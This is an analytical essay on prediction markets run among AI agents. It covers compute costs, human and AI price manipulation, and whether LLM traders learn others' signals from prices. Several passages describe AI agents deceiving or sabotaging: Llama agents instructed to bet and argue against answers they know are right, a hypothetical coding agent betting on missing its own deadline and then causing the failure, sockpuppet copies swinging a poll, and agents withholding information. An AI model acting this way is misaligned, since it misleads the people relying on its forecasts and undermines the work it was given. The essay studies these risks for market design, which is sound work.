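Someone who runs a market among AI agents can give them as much play money as they need and charge no fees. This meets one assumption of the market theories, that everyone trades at one price without costs. But an agent has to read, search and reason before it can tell whether a price is wrong, and the operator must pay real money for that computation. In the theory of logical induction, the program that sets the prices runs every trader itself and doesn't charge them for computing time, so even a tiny mistake is worth correcting.

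If agents have to pay for their computation out of their winnings, its cost works like a fee. An agent that moves an LMSR price from p to its own belief q, and is right about q, earns on average

b × [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Suppose b is $100, the price is 0.50 and it costs $1 to investigate a question. An agent that raises the price to a correct 0.55 earns only about 50 cents on average, so the investigation loses money. The price has to be off by at least 7 percentage points for the profit to cover the cost.

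The agent also can't know whether the price is wrong until it has investigated. If only one price in ten is wrong, the agent pays for ten investigations to find one error. The error must be about 22 points to be worth the $10 they cost. Smaller errors will persist, even if every agent is rational and has plenty of money to bet.

A larger b makes smaller errors worth finding. With b = $1,000, the agent in this example can cover its costs if the errors are about 7 points. But once agents can spend their winnings on computation, the operator's losses are real and could reach $693 per question. The agents also compete for the same reward. If five of them investigate a question and reach the same correct answer, the first to trade can take the whole profit, leaving the other four unable to recover their costs.

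The operator can keep agents from dropping out by paying for every agent's computation directly, whether or not the agent finds an error, as Begin and colleagues do. But the operator then decides how much effort each question receives, as the organizer of a poll does.

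## Whether a trader with a motive can distort the price

Informed traders can profit only if somebody else loses. A manipulator, who trades to move the price rather than to profit on the bet, may be willing to lose a lot. Economists disagree about whether manipulators make prices less or more accurate.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) makes the optimists' case that a manipulator is a source of profit for other traders. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and a manipulator raises its price from 0.50 to 0.70 in an LMSR market with b = $100. The manipulator loses $8.72 on average. A trader who knows the true chance can bring the price back to 0.50 and earn the same $8.72 on average. If finding out the true chance costs $1, the trader still earns $7.72 on average, so the manipulation gives traders a reason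 to investigate.

In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator wants the market price to be close to a target price. If the other traders know that manipulators tend to want a high price, they correct for this, and the tendency has no effect. They can't correct for what they don't know about the target, so the manipulator's trading still adds random errors to the price. These errors make gathering information more profitable, which can make the price more accurate on average. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post about this research, predicts that a real-money market open to almost anyone will become more accurate as traders learn of more rich groups that want to manipulate it.

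The argument assumes that other traders suspect manipulation, can find out the true chance, and have enough money to act on it.

### Tests in the laboratory and at the racetrack

Early experiments supported the optimists. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they had the answer. In some markets, the researchers gave certain traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew which way these traders would push the price and allowed for it, so these markets were about as accurate as those without the bonus.

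Oprea, Porter and colleagues, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who watched the market and forecast the outcome. The researchers paid manipulators more when more observers made the forecast the manipulators wanted. The manipulators tried to move the price but did not make the observers less accurate.

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then canceled them. The bets visibly moved the odds, but the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Some bettors seem to have taken the bets as a sign of inside information and others did not, and the two reactions roughly offset each other.

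Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out that the laboratory manipulators had weak incentives because they had to bear their trading losses. In the paper's experiment, eight ordinary traders each had 300 units of money and a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time. The manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money, and knew the outcome. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much money observers put on the wrong outcome, not on trading profits or losses.

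Without a manipulator, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all eight signals was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Observers with no experience of such markets did worse than they would have by guessing. The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the rounds they took part in, though knowing the outcome must have made this easier.

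Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favor the manipulator, and they ran only one session of 20 rounds for each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the experiment shows that a market that works well among ordinary traders can fail when one trader has a lot of money and a strong outside motive. The order book remained informative, because manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers. The most successful observers ignored the price and compared the number of offers to buy with the number to sell.

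### Random bets on 817 markets

In the largest field experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They chose 817 yes-or-no markets that had at least 10 traders and whose price they could move by 5 percentage points with 200 mana (about $2) or less. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups: in the first they bought Yes shares until the price rose by 5 points, in the second they bought No shares until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

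Because the markets were assigned to groups at random, any later difference in average price between those pushed up and those pushed down must come from the bets or from chance.

| Time since the bet | Gap between the "up" and "down" groups | 95% confidence interval | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 10 points | | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 75% |
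| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 56% |

After 60 days, more than half of the effect remained. The gap was 5.9 points among the 771 markets still unsettled. Other traders partly corrected the price, mostly in the first week.

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the correction may stop early for two reasons. The first is that traders dislike risk and have limited money. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders, each with 100 mana, whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. When an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%, the others bought more No shares or fewer Yes shares, but on average the price fell back only to about 53%. Pushing it back further would have required them to take more risk than the profit justified.

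The other reason is that traders treat the price as evidence. In the model, a trader who learns from the price changes their belief to

λ × price + (1 − λ) × original belief

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.4, a trader who believed 50% before the push believes 52% after it, and so sees an error of 3 points instead of 5. With λ = 1, every trader adopts the new price as their belief and nobody corrects it. Traders have to learn from prices to pool their private signals, as in Galanis's example of the company with three countries, but this also lets a manipulator mislead them.

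Prices recovered most in the markets where the model predicts a stronger correction. They recovered by 47% in a week if the same question was on Metaculus, where traders could see an independent estimate, and by 23% if it was not. They recovered by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the rest. The largest difference was between markets with the most trading in the previous 24 hours, where prices recovered by 51%, and the others, where they recovered by 19%. Only this last difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. These features were not randomly assigned, so something else about the markets may explain the differences.

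At the time, Manifold's traders could turn their winnings only into charitable donations, so they may have had less reason to correct errors than people betting for cash. When Manifold briefly offered a currency redeemable for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 markets with pushes of 4 points. The average bet cost them $15.72. The gap shrank over the next six days, but prices in the "up" group stayed higher each day. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were more active, but the sample was too small to be sure.

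### Why a small push may last longer than a large one

Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects of their bets on prices lasted partly because the new prices looked plausible. A move from 40% to 45% might reflect something another trader knows, while a jump from 40% to 90% without any news looks like a mistake.

Large errors are also much more profitable to correct, so they are more likely to repay the cost of an investigation.

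In one real example, reported by DL News, a Polymarket user bought $3 million of shares in a Donald Trump victory on October 25, 2024, and the price briefly reached 99 cents because few people were offering to sell. But nobody has tested the idea by making random bets of different sizes. Rasooly and Rozzi also expect a price change of a given size to last longer in a very large market, because it would cost other traders more to reverse and they might think that whoever caused it was better informed.

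The researchers think their experiment understates the danger, because they made only one bet in each market. A real manipulator could bet repeatedly, vary the amounts and post misleading comments.

### Two election bettors

The best-documented case of apparent manipulation comes from Intrade, a now-closed prediction market. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined all of Intrade's trades on the 2012 US presidential election. One trader consistently bet on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, supplied a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks, and lost almost $6.9 million.

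On the afternoon of Election Day, somebody had posted offers on Intrade to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices between 28% and 30%, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above that level first had to buy all of those Obama contracts. As results came in, Obama's price rose on Betfair, a rival exchange, but barely moved on Intrade for several hours. Trading records show that most of the offers came from the same trader, who spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening. When the trader stopped at 9 p.m., Intrade's price quickly rose to match Betfair's.

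Rothschild and Sethi considered three motives. A trader who simply thought Romney would win could have bet more cheaply on Betfair, though Americans had trouble using that site. If the trader wanted to offset losses elsewhere, the bets were probably a poor choice, because the stock market did not respond to the candidates' fortunes as it had in earlier elections. Finally, the trader may have wanted to make Romney's chances look better to encourage donors, campaign workers and voters. Rothschild and Sethi find this motive the most plausible but can't prove it. They also doubt that the bets had this effect, because people could compare Intrade with other markets and were already discussing possible manipulation.

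A large bet doesn't prove that the bettor wants to mislead anyone. In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and Semafor reported that Trump's price had risen from 50% in early October to 61%. The trader told the Wall Street Journal, "My intent is just making money" (Fortune, 2024), and denied having a political agenda. Trump won and the bets paid off. In both elections, one person's money seems to have moved the price, but observers at the time couldn't reliably tell whether that person had information, a mistaken opinion or a political motive.

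A manipulator who wants to influence the public also needs people to see the price. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) matched Polymarket trades with news articles from 2024 and 2025. After one-sided trading moved a price by at least 5 points, articles cited that market about 33% more often than usual. News about the event could have caused both the trading and the citations, so this doesn't show that manipulators can get coverage by moving a price.

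Ibrahim and Zaki also divided the amount of trading that accompanied a 5-point move by the chance that an article cited the market in the following week. This gave $0.7 million to $1 million of trading per citation. The range was the same for obscure and prominent markets because journalists rarely cite the markets that are cheap to move. This is the amount a manipulator would have to trade, not the amount they would lose. A political campaign or large company could afford to trade that much.

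### Traders who can change the outcome

Some traders can influence the event itself, so the price may turn out to be right only because a trader brought about the outcome.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price rose over a five-minute period. A trader could buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin itself just before the end, hoping to push its price above where it started. After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. Part of the resulting price change reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests the trades did not reflect real news.

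Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of periods with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. A side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the end lost 1% of the time in normal periods, but 34% of the time when a last-second push went against it. They identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, which made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods. The researchers chose these accounts because of their profits, so some may just have been lucky.

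In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the Bitcoin contract by the average price over a window, soon set at the last 60 seconds, instead of the price at one moment. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price a sixth as much as before. Over the 79 days before the change, 921 suspected accounts had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, and over the next 79 days they made $8,000. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because Dai and colleagues had picked the accounts for their earlier profits. Better evidence that the change worked is that pushes against the favorite no longer succeeded more often than expected by chance.

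### Dishonest agents in a market and in a debate

Begin and colleagues tested whether groups of AI agents could still reach the right answer when some members worked against it. They told these dishonest agents to work out the right answer and then bet against it in a market or argue against it in a debate. The agents were all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and each run had 50 questions with two possible answers. The table shows how often the group was right with different numbers of honest agents.

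| Honest agents | Dishonest agents | LMSR market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

The market did better than debate when most of the agents were dishonest, and worse otherwise. Even then, an operator who knew of one agent to trust had no reason to use either method, because a single honest agent scored 70.2% alone.

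Begin and colleagues suggest that bad arguments spread through a debate faster than honest agents can correct them. In a market, the price formula makes it expensive to overturn a strong consensus. If honest agents have pushed the right answer's price to 0.90, lowering it to 0.50 costs $59, and lowering it further to 0.10 costs another $161. An agent that starts with $100 can't afford the full $220, but nine agents together can.

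The dishonest agents' losses probably matter too. The model answers correctly about 70% of the time, so an agent that always bets against its own answer loses about seven bets in ten. If it stakes 40% of its money on each bet at a price of 0.50, seven losses and three wins leave it with less than a tenth of its starting money. In a debate, a dishonest agent has as much opportunity to mislead the others on the fiftieth question as on the first. Begin and colleagues did not measure how much of the market's advantage came from these losses.

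Begin and colleagues also tested a second kind of dishonest agent, which skipped its bet if the price of the right answer was already above 0.65. With two honest agents and eight of these, the market's accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. The researchers' program, which knew the right answer, made the agents skip, although Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves. The test therefore shows that a market works better if manipulators give up when the price is against them, but it doesn't show that they would.

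The main comparison is also uncertain except with nine dishonest agents, because the intervals for the market and debate overlap in every other row. The paper gives the same 67.6% for a market with ten honest agents, so one dishonest agent seems to have done little or no harm there. The model is small by current standards, and the questions came from a test of common misconceptions. The honest agents' instructions didn't warn them that others might be lying, whereas the traders in the laboratory experiments knew they might face manipulators. A stronger model that expected dishonesty might do better in both the market and debate.

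### Manipulators whose money does not run out

In the market theories, bad strategies lose influence because they lose money and can't get more. But a real manipulator may bring in money from outside, or may gain more from the decision the price informs than they lose on the bet.

Suppose a company will start a project if the price of success is above 0.60. The true chance of success is 50%, and b is $100. A manipulator pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.65 and loses $4.72 on average. Honest traders push it back to 0.50 and earn $4.72 on average, and then the manipulator pushes it up again.

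Each correction earns the honest traders a profit on average at settlement, but ties up $26.24 of their money until then. If they have $1,000 between them, they run out after 38 corrections. By the 39th push, the manipulator has spent about $1,390 but expects to lose only about $184 of it when the contracts settle. Anyone who can raise the cash has a reason to do this if the project is worth more than $184 to them. On a public platform, such easy profits might attract new traders, as Hanson and Oprea could argue, but a market among ten AI agents has no new traders unless the operator adds some.

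An operator can stop AI agents from bringing in outside money by giving each a fixed budget of play money. This limits the damage an agent can do over many questions, but not on the one it cares about most. An agent could bet honestly until it owned a third of the money, the same share as the manipulators in Deck and colleagues' experiment, and then spend it all on that question. If every trader is a Kelly bettor and the others believe the event is 90% likely, this agent could lower the price to 60% by betting as if the event were impossible. It would lose everything if the event happened, but it might not mind if it had already influenced the decision based on that price. The guarantee for Kelly bettors limits the market's total error over all questions, so it can hold even if the price is badly wrong on the most important one.

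Agents that can influence the event raise a different problem. Suppose an AI agent is writing software and can also bet on whether it will finish on time. If the price of Yes is 0.90 in an LMSR market with b = $100, the agent can buy about 117 No shares for $20, and it profits by $97 if it then misses the deadline. A poll that paid agents by a scoring rule would create the same motive, because an agent could predict failure and then cause it. The operator could bar agents from betting on their own work, but might then lose the best-informed forecaster. Averaging the settlement price worked on Polymarket because it made the outcome harder to change, and operators could look for ways to do the same for other questions.

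Markets have an advantage over polls that average forecasts when one agent can enter as many copies. Suppose ten honest agents each forecast 80%, and a dishonest one enters ten copies that each forecast 0%. The poll's average falls from 80% to 40%. In a market, dividing the same money among ten copies gives them no more influence than one agent would have. But if the operator gives every new account $100, each copy brings in new money, and the market is as exposed as the poll. The operator therefore needs to limit each owner's total budget, which requires knowing who owns which agents.

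Limits on betting can also make the price less accurate. PredictIt's $850 cap makes it harder for one rich person to move the price, but it also limits how much people with good information can bet. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Trump's average chance of winning on PredictIt was 53% in the last month of the 2024 campaign, compared with 57% to 60% on exchanges without the cap. One election can't show which figure was better, but PredictIt's was closer to the 50% to 51% in poll-based forecasts, which were publicly available without running a market.

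## Whether AI traders learn from prices what others know

A manipulator's trades can mislead traders who learn from prices, but traders who ignore prices can't combine what they know. When each trader has a private signal, the price reflects all the signals only if later traders work out from earlier trades what the earlier traders saw. People often fail to do this in laboratory markets. AI agents often managed it when the reasoning required was short and mostly failed when it was long.

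### Reading a signal from a price

Galanis tested several versions of the puzzle about a company that sells in three countries. In the easiest version, the company reaches its profit target if sales are high in at least two countries. As before, each country has a 50% chance of high sales, and each trader sees the result for one country. Sales are in fact high in all three.

The first trader knows that one country has high sales and that the company needs at least one more. The chance that both other countries have low sales is 25%, so the trader moves the price to 0.75. If the trader had seen low sales, the company would have needed high sales in both other countries, and the trader would have moved the price to 0.25. The second trader can therefore tell from the price that the first saw high sales. It has also seen high sales, so it knows the company has the two countries it needs and moves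 the price to 1, which the third trader has no reason to change.

### Reasoning about what others think

Some inferences run through what one trader thinks another trader knows. The standard example is a puzzle called "dirty faces", which also has a version with hats. Three girls each wear a red or a white hat, and each can see the others' hats but not her own. All three hats are red. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red, which every girl can already see, and then asks each girl in turn whether she knows the color of her own hat. The first girl says no, and so does the second. The third can now work out that hers is red:

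1. If the second and third hats were both white, the first girl would have known that hers was red. She didn't know, so at least one of those two hats is red.
2. The second girl heard this answer too. If she saw a white hat on the third girl, she would know that her own was red. She doesn't know, so the third hat must be red.

Galanis's hardest version turns this puzzle into a market. Each trader sees the sales results for two countries instead of one, and the company reaches its target only if sales are high in exactly two. Sales are high in countries A, B and C, so the right answer is No. Each trader sees high sales in two countries but can't see the third, so each puts the chance of Yes at 50%.

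The first trader sees B and C and sets the price at 0.50. If both had been low, it would have set the price at 0, so the others learn that at least one of them is high. The second trader sees A and C and leaves the price at 0.50. The third sees that A and B are high and needs to know whether C is too. If C were low, the second trader would have seen that, concluded from the first trader's price that B was high, and moved the price to 1, because exactly two countries would have had high sales. The second trader didn't move the price, so C must also be high, and the third trader should move the price to 0.

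The third trader has to work out what the second would have concluded about what the first saw. It also has to notice that an unchanged price is evidence.

### When rational traders pool everything

Ostrovsky proved in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012) that perfectly rational traders will eventually make all these inferences if the contract is "separable". In one of his models, traders take turns changing the price under a market scoring rule such as the LMSR, with no limit on the number of turns. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no trader could gain by changing only its own. In every equilibrium of this model, the price of a separable contract approaches the value that all the signals together justify, even though traders may bluff along the way.

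A contract is not separable if, for some shared starting beliefs, every trader's estimate would equal the current price whatever signal they had received, even though the true value was still uncertain. Nobody would then have a reason to trade, so nobody would learn anything.

*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if a certain candidate becomes US president. A caucus-goer in Iowa knows whether the candidate will win the state's caucus. An analyst in Washington knows whether the caucus and the election will go the same way, but not who will win the caucus. Together they know whether the candidate will become president. But if all four combinations of caucus and election results are equally likely, each person's knowledge alone leaves them valuing the contract at 50 cents, so the price never moves.

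The problem disappears if both traders initially give the candidate a 60% chance in Iowa. The analyst then values the contract at 60 cents if the two results will match and 40 cents if they won't. The caucus-goer can tell from this price whether the results will match, and so knows who will win the election.

Ostrovsky's proof starts by supposing that trading goes on forever and an observer who sees only the prices still can't tell what the contract is worth. If the contract is separable, some trader then has a signal that makes its estimate differ from the price, and can make a profit that doesn't shrink over time. A rational trader would not pass up such a profit forever, so the observer's uncertainty can't last.

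The theorem assumes that traders start with the same beliefs and care only about average profit. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that pooling can fail even with separable contracts if some traders are unsure of the probabilities and dislike bets with unknown odds. Their experiment with prediction markets supported this. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out that whether a contract is separable also depends on who knows what. An operator who doesn't know how information is spread among the agents may therefore be unable to check whether a contract is separable.

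### What people manage in the laboratory

Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran the classic experiments with people. Suppose an asset is equally likely to pay 50, 240 or 490, and it will in fact pay 50. Half the traders know that it won't pay 240, so they value it at 270, the average of the other two payoffs. The other half know that it won't pay 490, so they value it at 145. Anyone who knew that it wouldn't pay 50 would value it at 365. If nobody offers more than 270, the traders can conclude that nobody has been told it won't pay 50, so it must pay 50.

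Plott and Sunder found that prices pooled traders' signals in two of their three series of markets. In one of these, each possible outcome had its own contract, and in the other, the asset paid every trader the same amount. Pooling failed when a single asset paid different amounts to different traders, because a high bid might then reflect either what the bidder knew or how much the bidder stood to receive.

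For decades economists took the two successes as evidence that markets can pool information. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat them with 144 students and four times as much data. The revised paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020), reports that the attempt "largely fails". A new design combining features of the original designs did pool information reliably, so Corgnet and colleagues conclude that pooling is possible but fragile.

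Other laboratory studies also found that prices leave out much of what traders know. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimated that prices reflected almost all the information that traders shared, but less than half of their private information. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, report markets where prices were uncorrelated with true values. AI agents could therefore match human traders even if their prices left out much of what they know.

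### Markets among three AI agents

In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, two versions each of Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, and two small open-weight models. Some groups had three copies of one model, and others mixed different models. Each agent started with £1,000, and they always traded in the same order.

The table shows the four versions of the puzzle. The fifth column gives the prices that three rational traders would set if each moved the price to its own estimate. The last column gives the probability that the final price assigned to the right answer in the median market.

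| Version | Sales must be high in | Each agent sees | Actual sales | Rational prices | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries | One country | All high | 0.75, 1, 1 | Near 1 |
| Medium | All three | One country | Third country low | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Near 1 |
| Hard | All three | One country | All high | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very Hard | Exactly two | Two countries | All high | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

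All four contracts are separable, and rational traders would reach the answer after one trade each. The agents' failures therefore come from how they reasoned or traded. Galanis compares the agents' limit to that of people, most of whom manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others think.

The good results on the two easier versions are weaker evidence of learning from prices than they seem. In the Medium version, the third agent sees low sales in its own country, which is enough to establish that the answer is No. This agent makes the last trade in every market, so the market can reach the right price even if no agent learns from another.

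In a sample transcript from the Easy version, the first agent correctly worked out a 75% chance. It should have bought about 110 shares to move the price to 0.75, but it bought 534 and moved the price to 0.995, which it described as "still below my true belief". The other two agents then bought 500 shares each. The price ended up right because of a trading mistake. On its second turn, the first agent wrote that the others might have had good signals, or might just have been overconfident because of its own large purchase.

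Groups of more capable AI traders less often ended with a price near certainty on the wrong answer. Capability made no clear difference to the median market.

Galanis also allowed public messages, extended trading from three rounds to six or nine, and told agents to plan for profits over all rounds. None of these changes made a detectable difference to accuracy. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small average effect of messages, but it could rule out only large effects of the instruction to plan ahead. Changing the starting price made no difference on average, though it affected the worst results in the Very Hard version.

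In a second wave of 1,728 markets, the agents received feedback from the first wave, but it did not help either. The feedback consisted of general findings, such as that trading third is most profitable and that public messages don't affect accuracy. It did not explain how to infer a signal from a price, so the second wave was a weak test of whether agents can learn to do this.

### Stronger models hedge

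In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares these markets with the January ones. A market is "right" if its final price was within 0.10 of the correct value, "hedged" if it was within about 0.10 of 0.50, and "badly wrong" if it was within 0.10 of the wrong value. The rest ended between these ranges.

| Version | Right: January | Right: April | Hedged: January | Hedged: April | Badly wrong: January | Badly wrong: April |
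|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 66.0% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The newer models were clearly better at the Easy and Medium versions. Their lead on the Hard version was small and could be due to chance. On the Very Hard version, they were not right more often than the older models, but they usually left the price near 0.50 instead of pushing it toward the wrong answer.

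Brier scores show whether trading did better than averaging the agents' separate estimates. The first column below assumes that each agent would have given the correct probability based on its own signals alone. In the Hard version, for example, all three would say 25%. The answer is Yes, so the score is 0.75², or 0.563.

| Version | Average of separate estimates | January markets | April markets |
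|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.063 | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Medium | 0.028 | 0.195 | 0.000 |
| Hard | 0.563 | 0.346 | 0.294 |
| Very Hard | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.293 |

The April markets beat averaging on three of the four versions, while the January markets beat it only on the Hard one. Averaging does unusually badly on the Hard version because sales are high in all three countries, which has a one-in-eight chance of happening. Some of the January markets' success there may also have been luck, because prices in the weaker groups drifted toward about 0.75 both on the Hard version, where the answer was Yes, and on the Very Hard version, where it was No. On the Very Hard version, an operator would have done better to leave the price at 0.50 than to let the agents trade.

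Hedging doesn't prove that the newer models couldn't solve the puzzle. The third agent should move the price to 0 only if it trusts the second to have reasoned correctly. Suppose it thinks there is a chance r that the second agent would have followed the argument and moved the price to 1 if sales in country C had been low, and that otherwise the second would have left the price at 0.50. Once the third agent sees the price still at 0.50, the chance that sales in C are low, and that the answer is therefore Yes, is

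(1 − r) / (2 − r)

If r is 1, this is 0, as in the theory. If r is 0.25, it is about 0.43, which Galanis would count as hedging. An agent could therefore reason perfectly and still hedge because it doubted the others. To distinguish such doubt from faulty reasoning, a researcher could have a program play the first two traders perfectly and tell the third agent that they play perfectly.

The agents' notes are some evidence that they did not see the solution. When Galanis asked the January models about the hat puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognized it in the market. Stronger models have come out since April and may do better.

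### Information that agents kept back

The three agents together knew everything that mattered, so honest public messages would have solved all four versions. But when Galanis allowed messages, the agents often left out what they had seen. In the sample transcript, all three said success was likely, and none mentioned its country's sales.

The agents' private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public messages 40. A shorter message doesn't necessarily hide anything, so Galanis also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public message revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Agents were most secretive in the first round. They were also more secretive if they had read the first wave's feedback that messages had no effect on accuracy.

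Messages didn't help in the Very Hard version, probably because the agents said too little or didn't use what they read. In theory, messages make no difference because rational traders pool their information without them, but that can't explain this result, since these agents didn't pool theirs.

A trader who plans to trade again has reason to withhold a signal, because other traders could use it first. A trader who won't trade again loses nothing by revealing it. But the first and second agents did not reveal more at their last turns. Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that continued after round 6. Galanis takes this as evidence that the agents were not planning ahead. However, the third agent always traded in those rounds, so the pattern may be specific to that position.

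A signal also stays out of the price if the agent that has it doesn't trade. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes markets among ten GPT-5.2 agents with private signals. In pilot runs, agents told to avoid risk put most or all of their money into other investments and rarely traded, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment.

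### Why logical induction doesn't need this step

In a logical inductor, a program computes the prices from all the traders' strategies at once, so traders can react to prices without having to work out what other traders know or why they bought or sold.

The same method would not pool the agents' private signals. If the three agents in the Hard version gave a program orders based only on their own signals, the program would set the price at 25 cents, although their signals together show that the contract is worth $1.

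Logical induction avoids this problem because its traders have no private signals. They can all use the same proofs and past prices. If combining three facts is profitable and quick to compute, some trader in the list already does it. In a market where each AI agent has a different confidential document, no trader can combine all the documents, so the agents have to learn from each other's trades. The theory's guarantees therefore give no reason to expect such a market to pool what its agents know.

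The theory suggests that an agent could also learn what prices mean from records of past markets. An agent that traded third in thousands of Very Hard markets could record how often the answer was No when it saw two good results and the price was still 0.50. It could then use that frequency to decide how to bet, without reasoning about what the other agents were thinking. If the other agents often made mistakes, the records would reflect that too. Galanis's feedback contained no such records, so the experiment doesn't show whether this would work.

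### Asking agents what they know

An operator who controls all the agents can skip these inferences by giving every signal to one of them. In the Very Hard version, that agent then only has to check whether sales were high in exactly two countries. This takes less computation than a market and no reasoning about other agents. When agents cooperate and can share their evidence, there seems to be little reason to make them communicate through prices.

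Sharing information is harder when the agents work for competing companies or hold confidential records. The agents may also have reasons to lie. An agent can send a false message without penalty, but it loses money on average if it pushes the price the wrong way. Debate lets agents question each other's statements, but it can't force an agent to reveal a document that only it has seen.

If the agents' only reason for secrecy is trading profit, the operator can ask for their signals after the last trade. Each agent's profit then depends only on the shares it holds and the outcome, so answering honestly doesn't reduce it. The operator would have to ask because agents may not volunteer the information, as Galanis found.

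The operator can also open more contracts. In the election example, Chen and colleagues add a contract on the Iowa caucus. The caucus-goer trades on it, so the analyst can read the result from its price before trading on the election. In the Very Hard version, the operator could add a contract on sales in each country. The first agent would move the prices for B and C close to 1. The second already knows about A and C. Once it saw the price for B, it would know that all three were high and could move the main price to 0.

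The operator has to fund a market maker for each extra contract. With b = 100, three more contracts raise the operator's greatest possible loss by up to £208. The operator also has to know which facts the agents might hold. Chen and colleagues prove that a market guaranteed to work however information is spread may need an impractically large number of contracts to forecast just one event. Even if the operator knows how the information is spread, finding the smallest sufficient set from a list of possible contracts is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

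## Whether AI traders make the same mistakes

Agents that share everything they know can still misread it in the same way, and averaging, voting or trading can't cancel a mistake they all make. AI models have similar training, and many groups of agents consist of copies of one model, so they may often make the same mistakes.

### The effective number of forecasters

Imagine N forecasters whose errors all have the same variance, σ². Every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's error gives no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N²:

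[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of M independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent forecasters that would do as well as the group:

effective number of forecasters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 40 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
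|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 4.55 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.17 | 2.41 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Averaging has a ceiling because it reduces only the individual part of each forecaster's error, not the part that all the forecasters share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the errors of language models in a similar way. If the shared part has a variance of 70 and the individual part 30, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0.7 and a single forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points. Averaging ten forecasters reduces the individual variance to 3 but leaves the shared variance at 70, so the typical error falls only to about 8.5 points. With 1,000 forecasters it is still about 8.4.

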